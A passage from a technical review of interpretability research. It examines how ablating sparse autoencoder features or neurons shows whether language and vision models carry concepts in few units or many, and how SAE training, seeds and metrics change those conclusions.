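Sharded features don't form a redundant encoding in the sense used here, although Zhang and Wang call the near-duplicates redundant. If only one of them is active on a given input, the other cannot replace it. Like the features for single words in the S example, they make the pooled curve flatter even though each input depends on one feature.

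### The part of the concept that the SAE leaves out

The SAE's features may not capture all of a concept. Suppose the logit difference m is 3 and the floor is zero, with the SAE's features contributing 2 and the reconstruction error ε contributing 1. If the researcher adds the error back during ablation, R(k) cannot exceed 67%, even after ablating every feature.

Leaving the error out of both runs lowers the starting value from 3 to 2, so removing the features brings the curve to 100%. A researcher might conclude that the features carry the whole effect, although leaving out the error had already removed a third of it.

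A good overall reconstruction score is little reassurance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, the two errors are related by

error outside the dominant direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

where each error is the unexplained share of the relevant variance and w is the dominant direction's share of the total. In Qwen the total score understated the error elsewhere by a factor of about 890. The SAEs for the other models left at least 12% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

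These figures do not measure how much of a particular concept is missing, since a concept can have a large effect on the output while contributing little variance. If the concept's direction is known, a researcher can calculate what fraction of the activation's component along that direction lies in ε. Another check is to remove only the error and measure how much m falls, although this also changes parts of the activation unrelated to the concept.

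### Training the SAE differently

Two experiments changed how researchers trained the SAE while keeping the underlying model fixed, and both found large differences in apparent concentration.

#### Video features

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the image model DINOv2 on the frames of short clips of people handling objects. They trained a standard SAE and two variants on its activations, each with 6,144 features. The "temporal" variant had an extra training term that rewarded similar feature activity at the same position in consecutive frames. The "raster" variant rewarded similar activity mainly in neighbouring parts of the same frame.

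For each SAE, they trained a probe to identify which of 174 kinds of action a clip showed. They then zeroed the features with the largest probe weights and tested the same probe again. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Features removed | Standard, top | Standard, random | Temporal, top | Temporal, random | Raster, top | Raster, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
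| 10 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 14.9 |

Ablating the first ten features of the temporal SAE reduced the probe's accuracy by nearly half. With the raster SAE, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points after the first ten features but by 10.8 after 500. With the standard SAE, it never fell by more than 2.8 points. The same image model can therefore seem to encode actions in a concentrated, intermediate or distributed way, depending on the SAE.

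The exact figures need some caution. Removing 500 random features from the raster SAE caused a 4.4-point drop, so up to two fifths of the drop from removing its top-ranked features may not be specific to them. The temporal curve also partly recovers as more features are removed. If the floor is chance (about 0.6%), removing ten features eliminates 47% of the measured effect, but removing 100 eliminates only 21%. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this kind of recovery to interactions between features with positive and negative weights, which their ranking by absolute size mixes together.

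The SAE used for each variant was the trained version most sensitive to ablation, so the contrast may be larger than for typical SAEs. Each SAE also had its own probe, and part of the difference may come from how the probes spread their weights. Like other probe results, these don't show which information DINOv2 itself uses.

#### Assigning a feature to each concept

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of features more directly. They trained a GPT-2 model further on invented biographies, then reserved one SAE feature for each of six facts, such as a person's birth city or employer. They used labelled questions to train each reserved feature to respond to its own fact, and left another 10,000 features unsupervised.

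They measured concentration from average feature strengths. If Bᵢ is feature i's share of the total average strength on questions about one fact, then

effective number = exp(−Σ Bᵢ ln Bᵢ)

top-1 share = the largest Bᵢ

The first formula uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. It gives small shares more weight than the squared-share formula introduced earlier. The table applies both formulas to the same three idealised cases of 100 features.

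| | One feature holds 80% | Shares proportional to 1/rank | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Effective number, from squares | 1.6 | 16 | 100 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 4.1 | 40 | 100 |

Effective numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. Yang and colleagues report hundreds to thousands of features per concept for an ordinary SAE, with a top-1 share near zero. For AlignSAE, the effective number is about 1 from the middle layers onward.

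This result is weaker than it looks. The shares are calculated from activity rather than from ablation, so a feature that is active on every question counts towards all six facts even if it distinguishes none of them. The paper's definition also sums over only the six reserved features, which limits the effective number to at most 6, so the figures for the ordinary SAE must include other features. If the AlignSAE figures cover only the reserved features, they leave out anything the other 10,000 features carry.

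Yang and colleagues also tested the reserved features by steering. At layer 6, adding the direction of a different fact's feature made the model answer that fact's question in about 85% of cases. Like other steering results, this doesn't show that the model depends on these features. Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one mapping comes from the supervised training and need not reflect the model's own structure.

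### Different random starts

Retraining the same kind of SAE can also change which features a researcher finds and how much removing them matters. In the small induction experiment, removing the top 50 features caused a loss of 10 to 19 points across three training runs with different starting points. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that two SAEs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features.

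Delisle and Tan found that in several models, the most important features were less stable across training runs than other features. They ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by single-feature ablation, then looked for matches in another training run, counting two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Many of the unstable features shared the dominant direction.

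The problem was largely fixed by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE, then adding it back to the output. This raised the matched share of the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Excluding the aligned features from the ranking worked about as well. The penalty on feature strengths also raised the share in GPT-2, from 6% to 95%. Sparsity and reconstruction error, the usual measures of SAE quality, changed by less than 1%, so they would hardly distinguish an SAE with stable top features from one without them.

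Part of the instability came from zero ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced the values of active features in GPT-2 with other nonzero values those features normally take, 83% of the resulting top 50 had a match, even without correcting the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did, so using a different replacement value doesn't always solve the problem.

Features that closely match in direction can still have different effects, because they can respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature and, separately, its closest counterpart in another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

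| Setting | Active features per input token | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches are not accidental. The settings differ in layer, width and density at once, so the table does not show which matters most.

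The failures could be due to splitting, where several features in the second SAE together represent what one feature represents in the first. Li tested this by adding together up to eight features of the second SAE, and by fitting a weighted combination of all of them. The fitted combination raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 in the setting with the most passes. So most features that lacked a good single counterpart also lacked a good replacement made of several features.

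Two SAEs with different features could still give similar ablation curves if ablating their top-ranked sets removed the same overall part of the activation. Li removed single features, not growing sets of them, so the pass rates don't show how much a whole curve would vary. A researcher could measure this by training several SAEs from different starting points, ranking the features separately in each, and plotting the range of R(k).

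### Using the curve to judge the SAE

*SAEBench* uses this dependence to evaluate SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues choose the concepts in advance and measure how well each SAE isolates them in a small set of features. Two of their scores come from ablation curves, where k, the number of features ablated, ranges from 5 to 500.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe like the one in the professor-and-nurse experiment. The researchers ablate k features linked to gender and measure how much better the probe then identifies profession:

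SCR(k) = (A(k) − A(0)) / (A_clean − A(0))

Here A(k) is the accuracy on profession after k removals, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained without the misleading correlation. The formula is the same as R(k), with A_clean in place of the floor. If A_clean were 95%, the improvement from 61.9% to 88.5% that Marks and colleagues achieved by removing 55 features would give a score of 26.6 / 33.1, or 0.80. The score is high only if the ablation removes gender and leaves profession readable.

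Targeted probe perturbation uses several classes, each with its own probe. For each class i, the researchers ablate the set Sᵢ of its k most relevant features and test all the probes:

TPP(k) = average of [Aᵢ − Aᵢ(Sᵢ)] − average of [Aⱼ − Aⱼ(Sᵢ)], where j is any class other than i

Aᵢ is the accuracy of probe i before the ablation, and Aᵢ(Sᵢ) is its accuracy afterwards. If removing a class's own features lowers its probe's accuracy by 30 points on average and the other probes' accuracy by 5, the score is 25 points, or 0.25. Because the formula doesn't divide by the largest possible loss, a probe that starts at 95% and falls to chance at 50% can contribute at most 0.45.

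Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and mainly report results for k = 20, which is few enough features for a person to inspect by hand. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both removal scores, though they were slightly worse than other designs at overall reconstruction. Their training requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages general features and reduces absorption.

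When two SAEs are applied to the same activations, a difference in their scores comes from the SAEs and the features selected in them, not from the model. A researcher using these curves to describe Gemma-2-2B would find its concepts more neatly separated with a Matryoshka SAE than with another design. A low score may mean that the SAE has divided up a concept the model represents simply, or that the model has no simple representation of the concept.

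Such scores may be unreliable. Delisle and Tan cite David Chanin's May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, as finding that several benchmark metrics are noisy and fail to track how well an SAE recovers known features, but they don't name the metrics.

Under the formula for spurious correlation removal, noise could matter more when the gap between the biased and clean probes is small. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point. An error of one point in A(k) changes the score by 0.03 if the biased probe is 33 points worse than the clean one, but by 0.2 if it is only 5 points worse. A change of 0.2 could easily reverse the order of two similar SAEs.

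## What measured curves show

Researchers have removed progressively more neurons or SAE features from many networks, and the results partly show whether networks carry concepts in few features or many. Older experiments removed neurons, mostly from image classifiers, while newer ones removed SAE features from language models.

### Removing units at random

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three image classifiers. The smallest recognised handwritten digits, and the largest, with 50 layers, classified photographs from ImageNet. They shuffled part of the training labels for some networks, which forced those networks to memorise. They then set growing numbers of units to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks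 trained on the true ones.

The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy from the removals than the five that did worst. Across 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the accuracy curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because a memorising network has more to store and should use more of its units, so removing units at random is more likely to hit an important one. On this explanation, a steep curve under random removal is a sign that many units matter. When a researcher removes the top-ranked units first, a steep curve means that few units matter.

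If effects add, removing k of N units at random eliminates k/N of the effect on average, however the units share it, so the average curve for random removals doesn't show how concentrated the effect is. Removing 10 of 100 units eliminates a tenth of an evenly spread effect every time. If one unit carries the whole effect, the same removal eliminates all of it one time in ten and none of it otherwise, which also averages a tenth. Any bend in the average curve comes from redundancy, other interactions or the threshold in accuracy. The variation between random orders is more informative because it is large when a few units carry most of the effect.

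The training method alone can create redundancy. Morcos and colleagues trained some digit classifiers with dropout, switching off 10, 20 or 30% of the units at random. When units were removed after training, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until about the same fraction was missing, then declined quickly. Dropout requires only enough copies of the information to survive the fraction dropped in training, so the flat start of such a curve reflects the training method as well as the task.

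Random removals can also affect some classes far more than others. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed half the units in single layers of small image classifiers. In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, removals in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and 0.4 on another. They found similar differences between digits, and suggest that the more sensitive digits take up more of the network or that the others have more redundant representations.

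Redundancy is the better of these explanations, because additive effects would remove about half of each class's support on average, however many units the class used. Accuracy may also understate the loss of support for classes that the network identifies by a wide margin. This fits the results from all three of their networks, where classes with more errors before the ablation tended to lose more accuracy. However, with only ten classes, none of the correlations was significant.

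### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond to only one class matter more to a network by comparing each unit's selectivity with how much performance fell when it was removed. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the digit classifier and was negative (−0.43) in networks trained on small photographs. They concluded that a network may not need its most selective units to perform well. Later work qualified this conclusion.

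Amjad and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify digits for each setting, then removed neurons in order of how much information they carried about the class. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the more informative and more selective neurons mattered more, at least in networks with ReLU units. The results differ because later layers contain more selective neurons on average, so ranking the whole network partly sorts neurons by layer. Ranking SAE features from several layers together could have the same problem.

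According to Amjad and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing units can have little effect on accuracy pooled across classes but a large effect on single classes. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they removed the ten units most informative about a given class. This lowered the network's rate of detecting that class by more than 40% on average.

Ranking units by their effect can also produce a steep curve for overall accuracy. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou estimated Shapley values for the thousands of filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed most of its accuracy on ImageNet. This shows that the network depends on a small set of filters, but not that any particular concept does. A filter that supports every class will rank high, and removing it may leave the network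 unable to classify anything.

### Properties of words

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* compares how many neurons carry different linguistic properties in translation networks. For each property, it counts the neurons with the largest weights in a linear probe, up to a quarter of the total weight. The count was a couple of neurons for the names of months, fewer than ten for full stops and for question adverbs such as "where", and several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

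This suggests that networks use fewer neurons to represent small, fixed groups of words, such as the twelve months, than large, open ones, such as nouns. But the counts come from probe weights rather than ablation, and each count covers all the words in a group. If different neurons respond to different nouns, the count across thousands of nouns will be high even if a few neurons are enough for each noun.

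The paper also reports ablations of the probe's input. The results depend on whether the researchers retrained the probe afterwards. With all the neurons, the probe was 93.5% accurate on English parts of speech.

| Neurons kept | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom tenth of the ranking seems to contain almost nothing about parts of speech when measured with the original probe, but a new probe can get most of the information it needs from those neurons. Giving each word its most common part of speech is 91.6% accurate, so neurons that help identify a word can do well on this task without representing grammar itself.

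For the translation networks themselves, the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of neurons in separately trained copies. Removing the top 50 of about 2,000 neurons lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in order of their probe weights did less damage than following the researchers' ranking, which is further evidence that a ranking suited to a probe may not suit the model.

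#### The sentiment neuron

Sentiment is the best-known case of a concept in one neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units alone separated positive from negative film reviews with about 92% accuracy. A classifier that used all the units did less than one percentage point better.

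Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest then tested whether the sentiment neuron was necessary. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), they report that removing it hardly affected a classifier's accuracy, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the neuron alone. One unit was enough to read sentiment, but many others contained the same information. The test measured a classifier trained on the network's activations, so it doesn't show whether the network itself needed the neuron to write a positive review.

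### Tasks defined by the prompt

Hoang and colleagues tested features of Gemma-2-2B on tasks it has to learn from examples in the prompt. In the Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words. For instance, the label for "produce" and "smell" might be "find". The model then sees a list containing one of these pairs among distractors and has to give the pair's label. The other tasks were copying, completing rules about fictional categories, and translating a word in the format of earlier examples.

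As in the copying test described earlier, the intact model's accuracy is 100%, and they selected the features active on at least 90% of the prompts. They removed these features together at the last token. Each cell below gives the number of features removed and the accuracy afterwards, with the average for matched random sets in brackets.

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
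| Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Fictional rules | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

The Word Content result is among the strongest evidence that a few features can carry a concept in a language model. Removing nine of 65,536 features eliminated at least 82% of the model's accuracy, while removing other features of similar strength and frequency had little effect. The true loss may be larger, because a model that no longer recognised the pairs could still get some right by guessing one of the labels in the prompt.

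But these are single points rather than curves. The number of features depends on how many passed the 90% test, so the results don't show whether removing just two of the nine would have done most of the damage. They also don't show whether the effects add. The type of SAE matters a lot too. For the fictional rules, removing 78 features of the ReLU SAE had much less effect than removing 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE.

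The nine features are also probably not specific to the Word Content task. The overlap figures that Hoang and colleagues report for the TopK SAE imply that four of the five copying features are among the nine. These four may serve any task that requires the model to use earlier parts of the prompt. The random sets cause a disturbance of similar size and do little harm, but finding out what else depends on the nine features would require a test on unrelated tasks.

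Even for prompt-based tasks, it isn't safe to conclude that a few features generally account for most of the effect. In the small induction experiment on the same layer of the same model, removing 50 features eliminated only 17% of the baseline accuracy.

### Countries and languages

In the *SAEBench* test that transplants the country of one city into another, a trained mask selected 2,828 features of the TopK SAE, compared with at most 22 for the prompt-based tasks above. But the mask had to work for many cities at once, so this count doesn't show that a single fact involves that many features. About 60% of the selected features were active in fewer than eight of the contexts that Hoang and colleagues examined, so most of them can matter only for a few prompts.

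When researchers look at one country at a time, much smaller groups of features have large effects. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) took the most active features at each token in Gemma-2-2B, linked those in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the prompt, and dropped any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The linked groups, which they call components, contain up to several dozen features. For most prompts, only two or three components had a large effect on the output.

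Removing a component often changed the answer in an understandable way. When the prompt asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, Beijing fell below 5% and the top answers were capitals of other countries: Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). Similarly, when asked to translate "love" into Spanish, the model's top answer was "Amor". Without the component for Spanish, it was "Love".

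Deng and colleagues also checked for off-target effects. The table shows the model's accuracy after they removed a component. Before the removal, the model answered every question correctly in all three groups of tasks. When they tested the removal of a component on its own group of tasks, they left out questions about the country, word or relation they had removed.

| Component removed | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
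|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Changes to verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components are therefore quite specific, at least on these three narrow tasks, but the verb components are not. The 100% scores also show that the intervention did little damage, even though it replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions.

The number of features in a component is harder to interpret. The China component spans nearly all of the model's 26 layers. The residual stream passes information from layer to layer, so many of the component's features may represent the same information at different depths. A group of 40 features could then amount to one or two per layer, and the concept would be concentrated in very few features within each layer.

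Deng and colleagues conclude that concepts are distributed over groups of features, because whole components steered the model better than single features did. Removing the feature with the largest effect and amplifying its counterpart for another country gave the intended answer in 83% of cases, compared with 96% for whole components. Single features worked in 83% of cases and whole components in 93% when changing the relation, such as from capital to currency, and in 75% and 90% when changing both country and relation.

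These results don't justify the conclusion. A single feature produced most of the whole component's effect, and because amplification can compensate for missing features, neither figure shows how many features normally contribute. Plotting the probability of "Beijing" while removing the China component one feature at a time would measure this more directly. Choosing the components without looking at the outputs would also help, since the researchers selected the country components partly because removing them changed the answers in the expected way.

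### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features for single words, such as "Paris". Single words are the simplest concepts for comparing SAEs, because it is clear which features in different SAEs correspond. The researchers looked for features whose directions closely match the model's input vector for a word, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in the word's logit where the feature was active. They compared each feature with a control of similar average strength from the same SAE.

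Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing a word's feature lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing a control did in 178 of 208 layers. A reduction is expected if a word's output vector resembles its input vector, because the feature then points towards the word's logit. But when Cho and colleagues used controls equally well aligned with the word's vector, the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

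The average effects were small, and they depended on the kind of word.

| Kind of word | Average change in logit | Features with a change above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words ("the", "of") | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.07 | 13% |
| Other nouns | −0.06 | 13% |

A change of −0.52 in the logit difference multiplies the odds of a word by 0.59, and a change of −0.06 multiplies them by 0.94. These changes can't be converted into shares of the effect without the logit differences in the intact model.

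The measure also captures only one use of the feature. The logit at each position is the model's score for the next token, so if the feature is active on "Paris" itself, the test measures how highly the model scores a second "Paris" right after it. A feature that helps the model predict "France" next could have almost no effect on this measure.

Removing a feature changed the logit more in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B with one set of SAEs, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. Early removals disturbed the layers that followed more than late removals did. This makes sense because a late feature can change the output directly, while an early one has to act through later layers. Late features may also be stronger, since activations tend to grow with depth. Dividing each effect by the size of the removed vector would help to separate the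 two explanations.

In two 8-billion-parameter models with SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, Cho and colleagues removed one feature for a word, then read the word's rank by applying the model's output step directly to the altered activation. The rank stayed within twice its original value in 96 to 98% of cases. They interpret this as local redundancy, in which other features compensate. But the rank would also change little if the removed feature had contributed little in the first place. Removing several features for the same word together would help distinguish the two explanations.

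### The need to call a tool

A language model acting as an agent decides at each step whether to answer directly or call a tool, such as a share-price lookup. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on SAE features to predict when a tool was needed. The probes were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. They then set the top-ranked features to zero in the probe's input on ten test steps per model.

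| Model | Features removed | Predictions that flipped | Average shift in the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
| Gemma | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Tatsat and Shater conclude that the signal is concentrated in GPT-OSS and more distributed in Gemma. The evidence for this is weak. If both probes flipped equally often, a gap at least as large as four flips against one would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The probability shifts differ more strikingly, but the two probes were built differently, and this alone might explain the difference.

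The probe for GPT-OSS used 200 features and a lasso penalty, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The probe for Gemma used 2,000 features and an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Suppose ten features always have the same strength and should have a total weight of 1. A lasso may give all of this weight to one of them, while an elastic net gives each about 0.1. Removing the top feature would then eliminate the whole signal in the lasso probe but only about a tenth of it in the elastic net probe, even though the activations are identical. Fitting the same kind of probe, with the same number of features, to both models would show how much of the contrast between them remains.

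Tatsat and Shater describe the effect of removing random features as negligible. They also say that their results apply to the probe, not the model's own decision, because they didn't have the model generate an answer after the ablation.

### The results on common terms

The table converts the results into shares of the concept's effect where possible. The floor is zero for accuracies and probabilities in tasks defined by the prompt, for induction and for the capital of China. It is 50% for the gender classifier. For true-or-false answers, the shares assume that a model without the concept would flip half its answers. The random sets for induction and true-or-false answers were not matched in activity.

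| Concept and model | Source | Features removed | Effect lost | Lost with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Content, Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAE | Hoang and colleagues | 9 | 82% | 6% |
| Fictional rules, Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAE | Hoang and colleagues | 20 | 82% | 8% |
| Fictional rules, Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAE | Hoang and colleagues | 78 | 29% | 6% |
| Copying, Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAE | Hoang and colleagues | 5 | 35% | 4% |
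| Induction, Gemma-2-2B | Independent researcher | 50 | 17% | under 2% |
| China in a question about its capital, Gemma-2-2B | Deng and colleagues | One component | at least 95% | – |
| Gender, classifier on Pythia-70M | Marks and colleagues | 55 | 89% | – |
| "Mary" as the recipient, GPT-2 small | Munigety | 1 | 26% | – |
| All recipients' names, GPT-2 small | Munigety | 15 | 10% | – |
| True or false answers, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Tiwari and colleagues | 16 | 26% | 2% |
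| True or false answers, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Tiwari and colleagues | 96 | 62% | – |

The most consistent pattern is that a concept looks more concentrated when researchers study one kind of input at a time. In GPT-2 small, one feature carries about a quarter of the preference for "Mary", but removing 15 name features lowers the average preference across all names by only a tenth. In AlexNet, ten units matter much more for one class than for overall accuracy. A few dozen features are enough to remove China from a question about its capital, whereas the mask for the countries of many cities contains thousands. Only the last comparison has the added problem of using different methods.

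Ablating random features has little effect. In every experiment in the table with a random control, ablating the selected features caused a much larger loss than ablating the same number of random ones. So even an effect that seems spread out is not spread evenly over an SAE's whole dictionary. Most of the selected sets are also far from complete. With the stated floors, more than a third of the effect remains after ablation in seven of the eleven rows.

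There is less evidence on how kinds of concept differ. In the translation networks, small, fixed groups of words involved fewer neurons than open groups. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, single features mattered more for digits and function words than for nouns. These results agree in direction, but the first counts probe weights for whole categories and the second measures changes in the logits of individual words. Function words are also far more frequent than most nouns, which could explain part of the difference.

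Depth has a clearer effect on the output. Cho and colleagues found larger direct effects in later layers across several models and SAEs. Of the 20 features with the most influence on the tool probe for GPT-OSS, 13 came from the last of the six layers tested. In Gemma-2-2B, components for relations such as "capital" are mostly in later layers, but most components for countries begin in the first layer. A late feature may therefore have more influence on which answer the model chooses, while the information the answer depends on can enter much earlier.

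There is little evidence on whether some models concentrate concepts in fewer features than others. The contrast between GPT-OSS and Gemma comes from one study with different probes, and the comparison between Llama and Gemma models uses different SAE collections. Changing the SAE while keeping the model fixed produced large differences, as with the fictional rules and the video features. A convincing comparison of models would need SAEs trained in the same way, the same ranking and output measure, and curves that continue until most of the effect is gone in each model.

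## When a targeted intervention is feasible

Suppose removing ten features eliminates 85% of a model's preference for "she" in biographies of women. This helps to correct the model only if the ten features do little else. If the model also uses them to keep track of who a sentence is about, removing them will damage many answers unrelated to gender. A researcher therefore has to measure how removing the features affects the model's other behavior before planning an intervention.

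### The off-target curve

The measurement needs an ability u that should survive the intervention, such as choosing singular or plural verbs correctly. The researcher records u after each of the removals used for the ablation curve:

O(k) = (u(0) − u(k)) / (u(0) − floor of u)

The floor is the score that guessing would give. Plotting the off-target loss, O(k), beside R(k) shows how much off-target loss comes with removing more of the concept. If the largest acceptable off-target loss is 5%, the best achievable removal is the highest R(k) for which O(k) is at most 5%.

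Testing one ability is rarely enough to check an ablation for side effects. The loss on ordinary text rises when the damage is broad, but it barely changes if the ablation destroys an ability the model seldom uses. Closely related abilities are a harder test, and some of them use the same concept legitimately. For example, an ablation meant to stop a model from assuming that nurses are women should still let it recognise "Mary" as a woman's name.

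Some of the *SAEBench* removal scores subtract one loss from the other, but a difference of 10 points could come from losses of 10 and 0 or losses of 60 and 50. The invented cases below therefore give both losses. The first number in each cell is the share of the concept's effect lost, and the second is the off-target loss.

| Case | Top 10 features | Top 100 features | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
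| Steep and selective | 85% / 1% | 95% / 4% | 90% / 2% |
| Steep but unselective | 85% / 40% | 95% / 70% | 80% / 35% |
| Flat over features, confined to one direction | 8% / 1% | 45% / 15% | 90% / 2% |
| Flat in every basis tried | 8% / 1% | 45% / 15% | 6% / 1% |

If the curve is steep and selective, a researcher can inspect the ten features and switch them off. If it is steep but unselective, the researcher knows which features the concept acts through, but deleting them would do too much damage to the model's other abilities. Weakening them, or intervening only on certain inputs, may still work. If the concept is confined to one direction, the researcher can subtract that direction rather than edit individual features. If the curve is flat in every basis tried, no known edit of the activations removes the concept without similar damage, and the remaining options are to retrain the model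 or control its outputs.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The professor-and-nurse experiment of Marks and colleagues comes closest to the steep and selective case. In their method, SHIFT, a person chooses which features to ablate. An optional last step trains the classifier further on the original biased data. The table gives percentages on a balanced set of biographies. The last column is the accuracy for the group the classifier handles worst, out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

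| Classifier | Match with profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, after further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

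The ablation should leave the classifier able to predict profession. Accuracy on profession rose because the classifier had been relying on gender, so the rise alone doesn't rule out damage to this ability. The classifier trained on balanced data is a better comparison, and it scored 4.5 points higher than the ablated one. Further training closed this gap, so the ablated activations still contained the information about profession.

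The further training also tests for leftover gender information. Because gender and profession always coincide in the biased data, the classifier could have improved by relearning gender from other features. However, its predictions still matched gender at a rate close to chance, so either little usable gender information remained or profession had become easier to read.

Human judgement worked as well as gender labels on average and much better for the worst group. Inspecting the features by hand was feasible only because there were just 67 of them. But the experiment covers only two professions and one classifier on a very small model, Pythia-70M. Apart from gender, the results measure only the ability to predict profession, so they do not show what else the model would lose without the 55 features.

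### Demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller tested selectivity in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and on five tasks. In each prompt, the model labels a list of eight items.

- Two tasks ask for the race or gender that goes with a first name. The model should keep this ability.
- Two tasks ask for the race or gender that goes with an occupation, where any consistent answer is a stereotype.
- One task asks for the level of education that an occupation requires, which has a factual basis but also leaves room for bias.

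There are 400 names and 41 occupations. For the occupations, they measured bias as the divergence between the model's labels and a reference:

KL = Σ P(c) log (P(c) / R(c)), summed over the labels c

P(c) is the share of label c among the labels the model gives an occupation. R(c) is an even split for race and gender, and for education it comes from US labour statistics. The bias is zero when the two distributions match.

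They ranked each task's features by gradient attribution and, separately, by correlation with the demographic labels, then zeroed the top 100 in each layer. If they intervened in every other one of the model's 42 layers, as they did in a later test, they zeroed about 2,100 features. Most would be inactive on any given token, but the set is still far too large for a person to check in an afternoon.

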